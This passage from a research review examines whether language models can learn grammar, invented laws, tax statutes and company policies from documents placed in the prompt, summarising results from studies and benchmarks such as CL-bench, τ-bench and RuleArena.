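That probably isn't the whole explanation. On Kachin, the supervised model scored 0.18 without documents and 0.01 with them. A score that low suggests broken output more than poor translation. The supervised model had also learned only from reference translations, so it had no practice reasoning before it answered. Some of the gap between the two methods may therefore come from the format of the answers. On Kalamang, however, the supervised model improved a little.

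Without the documents, the reinforcement-trained model scored no better than the untrained one, as the last column shows. This is evidence against the possibility that it learned tricks for raising chrF, which was both the reward and the test measure, because tricks unrelated to the documents should also work without them. Still, Šnajdr and colleagues had no human judges for the translations. The Kalamang score is also far below the 58 chrF that GPT-4.1, a much larger model, reached without such training.

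### Mostly a dictionary skill

A further experiment separates the effect of practice with documents from the other effects of training. Šnajdr's team trained Qwen on prompts without documents, then tested it with documents, and it scored 0.28 on translation into Kalamang. The untrained model scored 0.26, and the model trained with documents scored 0.35. Of the total gain of about 0.09, roughly 0.02 therefore came from training in general and 0.07 from practice with reference material.

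The team also retrained the model with one kind of material missing from both training and test. Translating from English into Kalamang, the model scored 0.346 with the full prompt. Removing the grammar passages lowered this to 0.332, removing the parallel examples to 0.273, and removing the dictionary to 0.263. Without any of the three, the score was 0.170. When the model translated from Kalamang into English, the grammar passages raised the score by only 0.002.

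So the models mostly carried over skill in using dictionaries and example sentences. The study lists no grammar book for Dinka, Wolof, Guarani or Kachin. This fits the finding by Aycock and colleagues that parallel examples account for almost all the benefit of the Kalamang grammar.

This doesn't mean the model couldn't use a rule, because it may have received the wrong passages. The program chose grammar passages by their overlap with the sentence, and a rule such as "adjectives follow nouns" may share no words with a sentence that contains an adjective and a noun.

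### Finding a rule and applying it

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Read it in Two Steps*, separated these two problems. They collected 109 grammar rules of Zhuang, a language of China that current models hardly understand, and paired each with a few sentences that require it, 608 in all. One rule puts adjectives after nouns, so "yellow hair" is *byoem henj*, literally "hair yellow". Every prompt included a list of the words in the sentence, which removes vocabulary as an explanation for the results. These are the chrF++ scores for Qwen-2.5-72B, the largest of their three models:

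| In the prompt, besides the word list | Into Chinese | Into Zhuang |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3 | 49.1 |
| A rule chosen at random | 29.0 | 49.3 |
| The right rule | 50.5 | 78.7 |
| Two examples of the right rule | 61.3 | 80.1 |
| The right rule and two examples | 68.0 | 91.0 |

Examples again helped more than explanations, but adding the rule to the examples gained another 7 to 11 points. This model could clearly use a grammatical explanation if someone picked the right one for it.

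Picking the right rule was much harder. When the prompt contained all 109 rules, which took up only about 4,000 tokens, the same model identified the rule it needed about half the time, and Qwen-2.5-7B did so 3% to 5% of the time. When Zhang and colleagues showed the models one rule at a time and asked whether it was relevant, the larger model found the right rule 85% to 89% of the time and the smaller one 55% to 68%. A keyword search placed the right rule among its first five results for 42% of Zhuang sentences and 27% of Chinese ones, which supports the suspicion about the grammar passages in Šnajdr's prompts.

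Complex rules were also harder to apply. When translating into Chinese, the larger model scored 65.6 with easy rules and 34.6 with hard ones, which involve about two operations each, such as adding an ending and moving a word. Zhang's team had GPT-4o rewrite the rules as short pseudo-code functions, with "if" conditions and explicit steps, and the score on hard rules rose to 48.6. Checking rules one by one and writing them as code together raised the score for translation into Chinese to 55.7, compared with 42.6 when the whole rule book was in the prompt, without changing the model's weights.

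Adding the right grammar passages raised scores on Kalamang by only about 4 points when the needed words were already supplied. Most sentences in that grammar require several rules at once.

### Languages made by cipher

A model may know something about Zhuang from related languages. Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot (2025), in *Explicit Learning and the LLM in Machine Translation*, ruled this out by making new languages from French and Latin with a cipher that keeps the grammar but makes the words unrecognisable. They gave each of their 1,400 test items its own cipher key and adapted grammar excerpts and dictionary entries to match. A translation earned full credit only if it was exactly right, and half credit if the only error was a misplaced adjective.

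GPT-4o-mini, reasoning step by step, translated 0% of items correctly into the new languages with only the dictionary. Adding the example sentences from the grammar excerpts raised this to 1.8%, and adding the full excerpts, with explanations, raised it to 9.5%. Accuracy fell steeply when items combined more rules. With the full excerpts, the model scored 66% on plural nouns alone (up from 15% with the examples), 3% on feminine plural nouns with adjectives, and 0% on most items that combined several rules.

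Marmonier and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on about 5,000 examples, most of them with the reasoning written out. Its score rose from 9.5% to 62.9% with the full excerpts but stayed under 2% with the examples alone. This is strong evidence that training can improve a model's use of explanations, as opposed to examples.

But the skill didn't carry over to a different kind of grammar. All the training languages were made from French, half of them with the letter order reversed and the grammar rewritten to match. On languages made from Latin, where noun endings show who did what to whom, fine-tuning didn't improve the model, and its score for translating from them into English fell from about 10% to about 1%. Training on simple French constructions also did little for more complex ones, although training on complex constructions helped more with simple ones. Marmonier's team suggested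 trying reinforcement learning, including GRPO.

### Worked analyses and invented sentences

Pei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning over Grammar*, did try GRPO, and it hardly helped. They worked with Xibe, from northwest China, and Chintang, from Nepal, two languages with collections of sentences that linguists have parsed by hand. They used these parses to generate a guide to each sentence, which combines words into phrases and phrases into clauses and gives the relevant grammar rule at each step. The model has to fill in the meanings.

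The guides were very effective when placed in the prompt. Qwen3-8B scored 31.2 chrF on Chintang with the guide, compared with 20.8 with a dictionary and a plain list of the relevant rules. Adding the list to the dictionary did not reliably improve scores. But a guide made from an expert's parse of the sentence in question already contains much of the analysis needed to understand it, which no manual provides.

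When Pei and colleagues trained models to write such analyses themselves, Qwen3-8B reached 25.1 chrF on Chintang and lost about a point on Xibe. Further training with reinforcement learning changed each model's score by less than 1.3 points. The models had learned the format of an analysis but still made mistakes in its content.

The two reinforcement learning studies differ in too many ways to attribute their different results to a single cause. Pei's team trained small add-on sets of weights, used far fewer training sentences, and sampled only four answers per prompt for most models, which they name as a likely limit. Perhaps more importantly, their prompts contained no parallel examples, so their models had to get the grammatical analysis right. Šnajdr's models could do well by combining dictionary entries with similar sentences, and most of their gain seems to have come from doing so.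 Pei's team also tested on the same two languages they trained on, so their result is not evidence against transfer to new languages, but it does cast doubt on whether a translation reward alone teaches a small model to analyse grammar.

Ravikumar, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026), in *A Factorial Study of Synthetic Data Generation for Low-Resource Machine Translation*, used the grammar book to produce training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash took example sentences from a grammar, swapped one word for another, and applied the book's rules to make the result fit. Ravikumar's team then fine-tuned the same model on thousands of these sentences, in 32 versions per language. The scores are chrF++ into English:

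| | Kalamang | Tuatschin | Mandan |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents or extra training | 11.3 | 22.3 | 10.5 |
| Grammar sections in the prompt | 27.8 | 23.5 | 11.2 |
| Fine-tuned on the book's real sentences | 12.7 | 26.4 | 13.1 |
| Fine-tuned on invented sentences, best version | 21.5 | 31.7 | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on invented sentences, average | 14.7 | 25.4 | 10.4 |

For Kalamang, putting the book in the prompt worked better than every attempt to train on sentences made from it. The best fine-tuned version did better than the prompt for Tuatschin, a Romansh dialect, and Mandan, a Native American language with very long and complex words. Ravikumar and colleagues suggest that a grammar helps most when the model knows nothing of the language, which is consistent with the Nepali and Guarani results. Mandan doesn't fit this explanation, because the model started at about the same level on it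 as on Kalamang. Missing vocabulary may be part of the reason, since the Mandan grammar has no glossary. The scores for the best fine-tuned versions are also inflated, because each is the highest of 32 attempts.

### From grammars to other manuals

These studies disagree less than they seem to about whether models can use explanations. Explanations helped a lot when researchers supplied every word and the one relevant rule, but very little when the model had a whole book or badly chosen passages. Training improves this skill on the kind of material in the training set, but it is less certain whether it helps with other material.

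Šnajdr's results are the best evidence for transfer, and they suggest that a system trained to use manuals in one field may also get better at using manuals in another. The evidence so far comes only from small models working on languages with a fixed prompt layout. Two of the five unseen languages, Wolof and Kachin, are also distantly related to training languages. Moving from a Romansh dictionary to a tax code is a much larger change than moving from Romansh to Kalamang, and Marmonier's model failed to transfer even from French to Latin.

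The possibility still matters for a domain-restricted system. Developers who withhold texts about institutions might well train the system to work from chemistry or engineering manuals, because that would make it more useful. If the skill transfers, this training would also help the system use a commercial handbook, even if it added no facts about commerce to the weights. A test run before the training would then underestimate what the system could do with the handbook afterwards. The effect may be smaller in large models, which may already have much of this skill. None of these studies trained a model on grammars and then tested it on a different kind of document, such as the invented laws in *CL-bench*.

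## Learning invented laws, financial instruments and procedures from documents

Tencent's Hunyuan team and Fudan University released CL-bench in February 2026. Its documents are much closer than a grammar to the kind of handbook that a domain-restricted system might find. They include the laws of invented countries, descriptions of new kinds of financial instrument, product manuals, game rules and tables of experimental data.

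The test has 1,899 tasks spread across 500 contexts, each with one or more documents. A context has 3.8 tasks on average and at most 12, and about half of the tasks build on the answers to earlier ones. Specialists in each field wrote the material, spending around 20 hours on each context and its tasks.

The documents could contain three kinds of material that a model hadn't learned in training. Some could be invented, such as a legal system for a fictional country, with precedents. Some could be altered versions of something real, such as a historical event or a scientific definition. Others could be real but obscure or very recent, such as the manual of a newly released product.

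To check that the tasks required the documents, Dou and colleagues gave 1,000 randomly chosen tasks without the documents to GPT-5.1, the model that had done best with them. It solved 0.9% of the tasks.

### One task, from manual to grade

SkyNet Logistics is an invented company that delivers goods by drone. One CL-bench task about it goes like this:

1. The context contains the company's technical manual, which lists the functions for logging in, steering, handling cargo and flying safely. One of them requests airspace, and the law requires operators to use it. Separate instructions tell the model to refuse unsafe requests and to offer a compliant alternative that uses only functions in the manual.
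2. A user asks for an urgent delivery of hazardous material to Sector 4 by drone D-998, in gusting wind. The user insists on a function called `force_launch_override()` to skip the safety checks. The manual has no such function.
3. Gemini 3 Pro refuses to use the override because the manual doesn't mention it, and writes a safer plan. But the plan leaves out the airspace request and never fills in the drone's number or the sector.
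4. A grader compares the answer with four rubrics, which are yes-or-no criteria that the specialists wrote for this task. The answer meets two of them, so it gets a grade of 0.

An answer counts as correct only if it meets every rubric. There are 31,607 rubrics, an average of 16.6 per task, and one task has 114. They cover facts, calculations and judgments, as well as completeness and format.

GPT-5.1 grades the answers. Its instructions also tell it to identify implicit requirements in the rubrics, such as language style, which could make it stricter than the specialists intended. Dou's team had two other models grade the answers, and both models' grades matched GPT-5.1's more than 90% of the time. People who checked 100 of GPT-5.1's gradings found over 90% of them accurate. If these figures refer to whole tasks, they are weaker evidence of accurate grading than they seem, because most answers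 fail and a grader that failed every answer would match GPT-5.1 about 80% of the time.

### Scores at launch

Dou's team tested ten models with their reasoning modes on, three times each. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| What the task involves | Tasks | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with specialist knowledge, such as law or finance | 663 | 25.3 | 18 |
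| Applying a system of rules | 566 | 23.7 | 17 |
| Carrying out a procedure | 471 | 23.8 | 19 |
| Finding patterns in data, or simulating an environment | 199 | 18.1 | 12 |
| All tasks | 1,899 | 23.7 | 17.2 |

Claude Opus 4.5 came second with 21.1%, and the other eight scored between 13% and 18%. GPT-5.2 scored 18.1%, well below its predecessor, GPT-5.1, because it more often lost track of long arguments and broke constraints stated in the documents. Reasoning for longer raised GPT-5.1's score only from 21.2% to 23.7%.

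### Regulations and legal advice

Two of the test's 18 subcategories are about law, and the models did much better on regulations than on legal advice. Every model solved more than 29% of the tasks on regulations, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. Qwen 3 Max, a model from Alibaba, scored over 25 percentage points lower on legal advice than on regulations.

Dou and colleagues attribute the gap to the kind of knowledge involved. A model can use regulations like a reference manual, finding the right provision and applying it. To give legal advice, it has to identify the parties, weigh the evidence and reason from legal principles to a conclusion. If they are right, a handbook would help a model more with filling in a form than with deciding whether someone should sue.

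The two tasks they print as an illustration suggest a simpler explanation. The regulatory task uses a real US appeals court opinion about a man who concealed a crime when he applied for citizenship. The user asks which immigration consequences his lawyer failed to mention. The user also asks for two quotations, one stating when the time limit for prosecution starts to run and one giving a test that the court took from an earlier case. A model can do most of this by finding and copying the right passages.

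The advice task uses the fictional Sol Accord Interplanetary Criminal Code. The user asks whether KOR-77 and a docking AI can each be criminally liable, for which offences, with what level of intent or negligence, and which authority has the right to prosecute. The model must give its verdict first and support it with sections of the code.

So the first task mostly requires looking up stated facts in a legal system that models have read a lot about, while the second requires applying new rules. Other regulatory tasks may well demand more than this one. But the 40% probably overestimates how often GPT-5.1 could apply an unfamiliar regulation to a new case.

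### Working out rules from data

The models did worst when they had to find patterns in data or simulate an environment. Dou's team concludes that inferring a law from evidence is harder for the models than applying one stated in a document. This would matter for institutions, because much of how a firm or ministry works is never written down, and newcomers have to infer it from what people do.

The subcategory scores don't fit the conclusion very well. On experimental data, where a model has to find a law in measurements, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of tasks, above its overall score, and Claude Opus 4.5 solved 26.9%. The other two subcategories lowered the average. GPT-5.1 solved 16.8% of tasks on observational data, and most models solved under 11% of tasks in simulated environments.

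Some tasks in this category require no induction. In one, the model is given a research article on the metal gallium and must provide the starting values for a simulation, which it can mostly copy from the article. Another is a question about an Ontario regulation on lifts. The category also has the longest inputs in the test, averaging 16,700 tokens against 8,300 to 12,200 in the others, and longer inputs lower scores in every category. With these differences and only 199 tasks, the category's scores provide rather little evidence about induction itself.

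### Ignoring the document and misusing it

Dou's team also sorted the failures by type, and one answer could count under more than one. GPT-5.1 ignored relevant context in 55.3% of its failures and misused context in 61.5%. For Doubao 1.6, one of the weakest models, the figures were 66.3% and 63.0%. Better models overlook less of a document, but their failures involve misuse about as often as those of weaker models. Between 33% and 46% of failures involved a wrong format. Refusals were rare, at 3.3% or less, and most of them wrongly stated that the documents didn't contain enough information.

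One example of misuse comes from a task about course registration at a law school. The course book allows 13 to 18 credits a semester and 29 to 32 a year. A student who took 15 credits last semester asks for two schedules, one with the fewest credits possible and one with the most. The schedules should have 14 and 17 credits, which would bring the year's total to 29 and 32. GPT-5.2 got the first schedule right but put 18 credits in the second, which would bring the total to 33.

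The model applied the semester limit correctly but failed to combine it with the yearly limit, and institutional rules often interact in this way. Marmonier's cipher languages exposed the same weakness.

Longer documents made all kinds of tasks harder. Most models solved roughly 25% to 35% of tasks when the context was under 4,000 tokens, but only 5% to 10% when it was over 32,000. GPT-5.1 did best at the longer length, solving 16.2%. It isn't clear how much of the drop comes from length itself, since a long document usually contains more to learn. The longest input in the test is shorter than the Kalamang grammar that Aycock's team used, and a country's tax law is far longer than either. A system that relied on documents that long would have to search them and read parts, which CL-bench doesn't test.

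### Does 23.7% mean that models can't learn from documents?

Dou and colleagues say that language models have yet to achieve effective context learning, but the scores suggest that models can learn from context to some extent. GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of the tasks without the documents and nearly a quarter with them, which the team counts as a sign of some real ability.

The grading also hides most of what the models got right. Zhong and colleagues scored each rubric separately:

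| | Rubrics met (%) | Tasks solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning effort | 76.0 | 22.6 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 70.3 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 69.4 | 14.1 |

GPT-5.1 met 80% of the rubrics on specialist knowledge, 75% on procedures, 73% on rule systems and 70% on data and simulation. It failed 281 tasks by a single rubric each, and passing those tasks would have raised its score to about 37%.

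A little arithmetic shows how severe the all-or-nothing rule is. Suppose a model has a 76% chance of meeting each rubric, independently of the others. On a task with the average number of rubrics, its chance of meeting all of them is

$$0.76^{16.6} \approx 0.01$$

or about 1%. The real figure is much higher because a model's failures cluster on certain tasks. But the same arithmetic applies to the test without documents. A score of 0.9% doesn't show that GPT-5.1 met almost no rubrics from what it already knew, and for all anyone can tell from that score, it may have met quite a lot.

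The rubric-level score of 76% can't simply replace the 23.7% as a measure of learning, because some rubrics require a friendly tone or a title in bold, which a model can provide without learning anything about interplanetary law. Measuring how much the documents contributed would also require the rubric-level score without the documents, which neither study reports.

Some rubrics also seem to measure the wrong thing. In the task about Ontario's lifts, the user asks which corporation the regulation keeps mentioning. One rubric requires the corporation's exact name, another requires the answer to admit that the excerpt doesn't identify it, and a third prohibits any identification that the excerpt doesn't support. It's hard to see how any answer could meet all three. GPT-5.1 correctly named the Technical Standards and Safety Authority and explained that the name came from its own knowledge,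 but it would have failed regardless of these rubrics because it also left out a required quotation.

In other cases the model clearly understood the document. GPT-5.2 calculated the right angle for an electron entering a magnetic field and failed partly because it didn't state the units of the columns. Gemini 3 Pro learned an invented programming language, EZLang, from its documentation well enough to write working code, but the program didn't do what the user asked. The user wanted it to check the time every 30 minutes until 5:30 pm. Gemini made it wait one second between checks and stop after five checks, so that it would be easier to try out.

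How well people would do is also unknown. Dou's team has no human scores, because the specialists who wrote the documents know them too well and other people may lack the background to follow them. An ordinary reader given an afternoon might also score well below 100%.

### Requirements that nobody mentioned in the question

Zhong and colleagues divided the rubrics into two groups to find out which kind the models were failing. Content rubrics depend on what the answer states, while specification rubrics depend on whether it follows a local rule about form, procedure, checking or required action. In their example, a long manual for logging anomalies requires the exact flag "Sequence_Gap_Warning" whenever an event number is missing, so an answer that spots the gap but omits the flag is wrong.

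A model and a rule-based program each classified every rubric, and a label counted only if both agreed. Of all the rubrics, 55.4% were labeled specification, 22.6% were labeled content, and the rest were left as ambiguous. Among the 281 near misses, 75.3% of the missed rubrics were specifications.

These requirements were mostly fair. The user's question revealed few of them, but a reader could trace 95.5% to the task or its documents, usually to an explicit statement. When Zhong's team asked the model to list the requirements in a document, its list covered 94.4% of those in rubrics it hadn't seen. So the model could find the rules when asked, but often didn't follow them when answering a question.

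The specification group covers much more than formatting. Its largest part, at 42.9%, concerns checks and special cases. Another 14.7% are prohibitions and 12.6% concern the order of steps, while tone and style make up only 1.2%. Much institutional work consists of requirements like these. A registry can reject an application because one signature is missing, however well the applicant understands company law, so an all-or-nothing grade is quite realistic in that setting. But a registry usually tells the applicant what is missing and lets them try again, and CL-bench gives a model no second chance.

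### What raises the score

With GPT-5.1, the twelve existing methods of retrieval, reflection and checking that Zhong's team tried scored between 19.0% and 23.3%, compared with 22.6% for putting everything in the prompt. All twelve scores equal a whole number of tasks out of 300, which suggests that the team ran these methods on a sample. Chance can easily shift a score by 2 or 3 points in a sample of that size, so the ranking of the methods means little, though it's still fairly clear that none of them helped much.

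As with grammar rules, search probably fails here because a rule about how to report an anomaly may share few words with a question about an anomaly.

Their own method works in four steps:

1. The model reads the task and documents and writes a private list of everything a valid answer must do.
2. It drafts an answer with the list in view.
3. It goes through the list and marks each requirement as satisfied, partly satisfied or violated.
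4. It repairs the draft.

The model never sees the task's rubrics. With this method, GPT-5.1 solved 28.1% of tasks, up from 22.6%, and Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen3.5-27B gained 6.2 and 5.3 points. The gains seem to come from the list itself, because the model did worse with a list from a different task than with no list, and general self-criticism with the same amount of computing did no better than the plain prompt.

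The gain of 5.6 points came from a procedure that anyone could copy, without training or better documents. A low score on a safety test that gives a restricted model only a handbook and a plain question would therefore not reflect whatever such a procedure adds. Even with the procedure, the model failed nearly 72% of tasks, although it could list most of the requirements.

### Scores since the launch

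Zhong's team described its 28.1% as the state of the art in July 2026. The model behind this result dates from 2025, as do all the models in CL-bench's launch results, so 28.1% is best read as a minimum for what current systems could reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, takes its CL-bench figures from the benchmark's public leaderboard.

*CL-bench Life* (2026), a newer companion test from the same teams, replaces professional documents with messages, scattered notes and records of what people did. In one task, a model has to find the largest recurring drain on someone's money in four months of bank statements. Epoch AI lists 405 tasks and 5,348 rubrics for the test. A secondary account, besthub.dev's *Can Large Language Models Truly Understand Your Daily Life?*, reports that GPT-5.5 scored highest of twelve models, at 22.2%, and that the average was 14.5%.

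Here too, scores without the context were near zero, and they rose when the graders accepted answers that met only some of the rubrics. Extra attempts at a task soon stopped producing new successes, and the share of tasks that a model solved on every attempt fell quickly. GPT-5.5's low score suggests that newer models still have this kind of difficulty. But the two tests use different material, so that score doesn't show how much GPT-5.5 would improve on 23.7% in CL-bench itself.

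### What the models already knew

The main limit of CL-bench as evidence about a domain-restricted system is that every model tested had already learned about real law, finance and management. The Sol Accord is new, but the question about it uses "criminally liable", "intent", "negligence" and "prosecute". A model trained on thousands of judgments has already learned what these terms mean, what sort of facts are relevant to them and what a legal argument looks like. It needs the code only for the particular offences and the division of authority. Dou and colleagues similarly say that their test as a whole provides new knowledge but relies on the reasoning ability the model already has.

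The same is true of the student's timetable and the drone company's manual. CL-bench therefore measures how well a model that already understands institutions in general can learn the details of a particular one from a document. If developers had filtered that general understanding out of the training data, the model would probably score lower, since a criminal code seldom explains what a prosecution is for.

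A model with less knowledge from training might not score lower on every task. Some of the documents contradict what models learned in training, and such a model could do better on those. In the Ontario task, GPT-5.1 used its knowledge of the real authority to give a name the excerpt didn't support. A model without that knowledge would probably have answered that the text doesn't identify the authority.

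## Applying tax statutes, company policies and staff handbooks placed in the prompt

Specialists invented legal systems for CL-bench so that no model could already know them. Real statutes and handbooks are harder to test with because a model has often read them, or similar ones, in training. A good score on tax questions may therefore depend little on the tax code in the prompt. The simplest way to find out how much the text contributes is to remove it from the prompt, which researchers have tried with US tax law and with the policies of an airline and a shop.

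### US tax law with and without its text

*Can GPT-3 Perform Statutory Reasoning?* (Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2023) tested the strongest GPT-3 model then available on cases about nine sections of the US tax code. Each case gives a few facts and a claim, and the model must decide whether the claim follows. For example, Bob is Alice's brother, and the claim is that Alice "bears a relationship" to Bob under a particular subparagraph. Guessing would get about half of the 100 test cases right.

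The team put the questions in five ways, each with and without the text of the law. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| What else the prompt contained | With the statute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71 | 38 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 65 | 49 |
| Four similar solved cases | 48 | 53 |
| Four similar solved cases and "Let's think step by step" | 60 | 48 |
| Ten solved cases with the reasoning written out | 57 | 57 |

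On average, the statute's text raised accuracy from 49% to 60%. Each score has a margin of error of about 8 points either way, so the row in which the statute seems to lower accuracy is weak evidence that it does. The 33-point gain in the first row probably overstates the benefit, since the score without the statute, 38%, is worse than guessing.

GPT-3 had almost certainly seen this law in training. When Blair-Stanek's team showed it the nine sections without their numbers, it correctly identified eight. But when the team asked it to recite 530 sections from across US federal law, it never reproduced one exactly and often gave the gist of a different section. In the case about siblings, it placed brothers and sisters in subparagraph (A), when the law lists them in (B). Many of the questions depend on numbering like this, and a tax lawyer without the code at hand might get them wrong too.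 The closed-book scores therefore understate what the model had learned about tax.

Open-book scores can mislead in the opposite way. In *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, Xiao and Cai (2026) audited nine public tests of applying written rules, including LegalBench, a collection of legal tasks that reuses these tax cases. In one question they examined, the extract given to the model lacks the table of tax rates needed for the answer, so a model can get it right only by guessing or by remembering the rates from training.

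### A statute in invented words

To rule out memory altogether, Blair-Stanek and colleagues wrote a program that generates statutes out of nonsense words. Here is a statute of the same kind, made up for this report:

> **Section 12. Definition of varnock**
>
> (a) The term "varnock" means (1) any tessil, or (2) any dromble.
>
> (b) The term "tessil" means (1) any quenty, or (2) any ploor.
>
> (c) The term "dromble" means (1) any haskin, or (2) any wimfer.

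Section 12(b) does not apply to Maya because it covers tessils, and Maya is a haskin, which is a dromble under section 12(c).

This statute is two wide and two deep, meaning that each term covers two others and a reader has to follow at most two definitions to get from the bottom to the top. GPT-3 got 78% of such questions right, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy fell to 69% when each term covered four others. In 2,204 of its 2,272 errors, it decided that a section applied when it didn't. In one example, it correctly worked out which branch the person belonged to, then said the other branch applied. The model did no better when the team rewrote the statutes as plain numbered sentences, so the legal layout wasn't the cause.

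Adding two solved examples to the prompt raised GPT-3's score on the simplest statutes from 78% to 100%. So GPT-3 could follow two definitions in a row, and much of its trouble was probably with what "applicable" meant in the question. Rewording the question alone moved its accuracy between 52% and 77%. GPT-3 still made errors on deeper statutes when given similar examples, scoring 87% on statutes two wide and three deep and 81% on those three wide and three deep. Many sections of real US law are five levels deep.

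These results are old, and today's models are far stronger. The experiment's design still matters because the words in the statute have no meaning, so training could only have supplied English, logic and a general sense of how statutes work. With only that knowledge, a model from 2022 could apply a short new law perfectly after seeing two examples.

### An airline and a shop without their policies

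Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test, *τ-bench*, on customer-service agents, which are models that can act through software as well as write. The agent's instructions include a policy document. It talks to a customer, played by another model, and can look up and change records in a database. A program counts the task as solved if the database ends up in the one correct state and the agent has told the customer what they needed to know. There are 115 tasks about an online shop and 50 about an airline. In one airline task, a customer wants to change a basic economy flight. The policy forbids this, so the agent has to refuse and offer to cancel and rebook.

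Yao's team then deleted the policy from the agent's instructions. These are the percentages of tasks solved:

| | Airline, with policy | Airline, without | Shop, with policy | Shop, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 33.2 | 10.8 | 61.2 | 56.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 10.8 | 9.6 | 20.0 | 14.5 |

GPT-4o lost two-thirds of its airline score but only 7% of its shop score when the policies were removed from the prompt. Yao and colleagues attribute the difference to the shop's policy being close to common sense, while the airline's is full of arbitrary details, such as baggage allowances that vary with cabin and membership tier. They think GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing from the airline policy because it couldn't process such complicated rules.

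After the deletion, part of the policy remained in the agents' tools, which have names like "exchange delivered order items" and return an error for some forbidden actions. Most of the failures at the shop also had little to do with policy. Of 36 failed conversations the team examined, 55% involved wrong details or information, and only 25% involved a wrong decision about what the rules allowed.

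Even so, this is some of the most useful evidence on how much knowledge comes from training and how much from a document. In the shop test, training had already supplied nearly everything that the policy could add. A domain-restricted system that had never been trained on text about refunds and exchanges would presumably start far below 56.8%. The shop's policy could then add much more, but the system might also have more trouble using it. The test can't separate these possibilities, because both models had already learned how shops work.

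A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also use tools, according to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for such tasks. Both versions use short policies, and all tasks in the same field share one policy.

### Missing a rule, misreading it and miscalculating

*RuleArena* (Zhou, Hua and colleagues, 2024) tests models on 816 problems in three fields: American Airlines' baggage fees, player contracts and trades in the NBA (the US basketball league), and US income tax. The models are always given the rules, which take up as many as 20,000 tokens. The scores therefore don't measure how much the text adds, but they are better evidence about why a model still fails when it has the right text.

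Some failures come from overlooking a rule. If a bag is both too heavy and too large, the airline charges only the higher of the two fees, but one model added them and got $230 instead of $200. Others come from misreading a rule, most often by confusing it with a similar one. A basketball team under the league's salary cap could offer a player up to $7,982,587 in his first year, but a model used the exception for teams over the cap, which allows $12,812,569. Some are arithmetic errors. One model calculated 24% of $146,144 as $35,094.56, which is $20 too much.

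Zhou's team measured how many of the needed rules a model used, and how many of those it applied correctly. The table gives percentages for GPT-4o and for o1-preview, an early reasoning model (one that works through a problem at length before answering), without solved examples:

| Problems | Model | Needed rules used | Used rules applied correctly | Answers correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, easiest | GPT-4o | 61.6 | 86.2 | 2 |
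| | o1-preview | 88.8 | 96.8 | 54 |
| Airline, hardest | GPT-4o | 54.8 | 81.3 | 0 |
| | o1-preview | 85.5 | 95.8 | 21 |
| Tax, easiest | GPT-4o | 100 | 96.5 | 42 |
| | o1-preview | 100 | 99.2 | 72 |
| Tax, hardest | GPT-4o | 90.8 | 94.5 | 0 |
| | o1-preview | 97.6 | 91.4 | 19 |

On the hardest tax problems, GPT-4o used 91% of the rules and applied 95% of those correctly, but solved none of the problems. One error in a chain of calculations makes the final figure wrong, just as one missed rubric fails a whole task in CL-bench. In *RuleTrek* (2026), a newer test, the average tax decision depends on about 12 linked rules, so a model that applied each rule correctly 95% of the time would get about 54% of the decisions right if its errors were independent.

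On the airline problems, models failed mostly because they missed rules, usually ones that apply only in certain conditions, such as those for overweight bags. On the basketball problems, they also used irrelevant rules. Even on the easiest of these, only 65% of the rules GPT-4o used were relevant, compared with 74% for o1-preview.

To see how much arithmetic mattered, Zhou and colleagues had models write a short Python program to do the calculations. GPT-4o's score rose from 32% to 44% on the easiest airline problems and from 16% to 33% on the middle level. Both conditions included one solved example, which raised the starting scores. Most of the failures remained, and those came from mistakes with the rules.

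Another of their experiments helps show whether long documents are hard because of their length or their content, a question CL-bench left open. Adding blank tax forms, whose rules had no effect on the answer, lowered every model's score considerably, while adding the same amount of meaningless text made little difference. At this length, then, the difficulty came from the other plausible rules in the prompt, and an entire tax code contains a great many of those.

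Some of the tax scores are too low because some of the official answers are wrong. A line on the tax form requires the filer to enter zero if a subtraction comes out negative, but the program that produced the answers ignored this rule. In one problem it calculated a refund of $387 for a taxpayer who owed $703. Xiao and Cai found that correcting the mistake changes 27 of the 300 tax answers, so a model that followed every rule would have scored about 91% against the original answers.

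### Which errors have shrunk

Calculation errors have declined the most. Blair-Stanek's team left out the cases that ask for an amount of tax, because GPT-3 was so bad with large numbers. LegalBench includes 96 of these cases, but for a long time its scoring program understated how well models did because it deleted decimal points, reading $259,487.13 as nearly $26 million. When Xiao and Cai fixed this, the share of accepted answers rose by more than 80 percentage points for each of the three models they checked, so each must get more than 80% of the amounts to within about 10% of the correct figure, which is the margin the scorer allows. Agents can now also routinely run code, which prevents most simple arithmetic errors.

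Models also miss fewer rules than they used to, at least when there are few rules. The table shows a large improvement from GPT-4o to o1-preview on airline fees. Large sets of rules are still a problem. *Beyond Similarity* (2026) divided the basketball agreement into 195 rules and tested DeepSeek-V4 on 156 of RuleArena's problems. The model did better with about 21 rules selected for each problem than with all 195, and its best score was 44.2%. In 2024, o1-preview averaged about 41% on the full basketball set. Results on the airline problems look similar. *Policy-as-logic for robust reasoning over rules* (2026) cites another team's scores, which range from 0% for Kimi K2 to 40% for GPT-5.1, compared with an average of 37% for o1-preview. The setups may differ too much for a strict comparison, but nothing here suggests that these problems have become easy.

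Models seem to have improved least at reading rules correctly, especially rules with exceptions. *RuleWeaver* (2026) gives models 200 rules and found that they consistently struggled to handle exceptions and to find every rule that applies. They met the requirement to avoid outside facts 91.2% of the time, so they were mostly working from the text. However, *RuleWeaver* mostly tested models with reasoning modes off, and they might do better with stronger settings. *DeonticBench* (2026), which has 6,232 tasks on taxes, baggage, immigration and housing law, includes reasoning models. They were still weak on its hard subsets, and extra reasoning effort didn't consistently help.

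### Agents with a staff handbook

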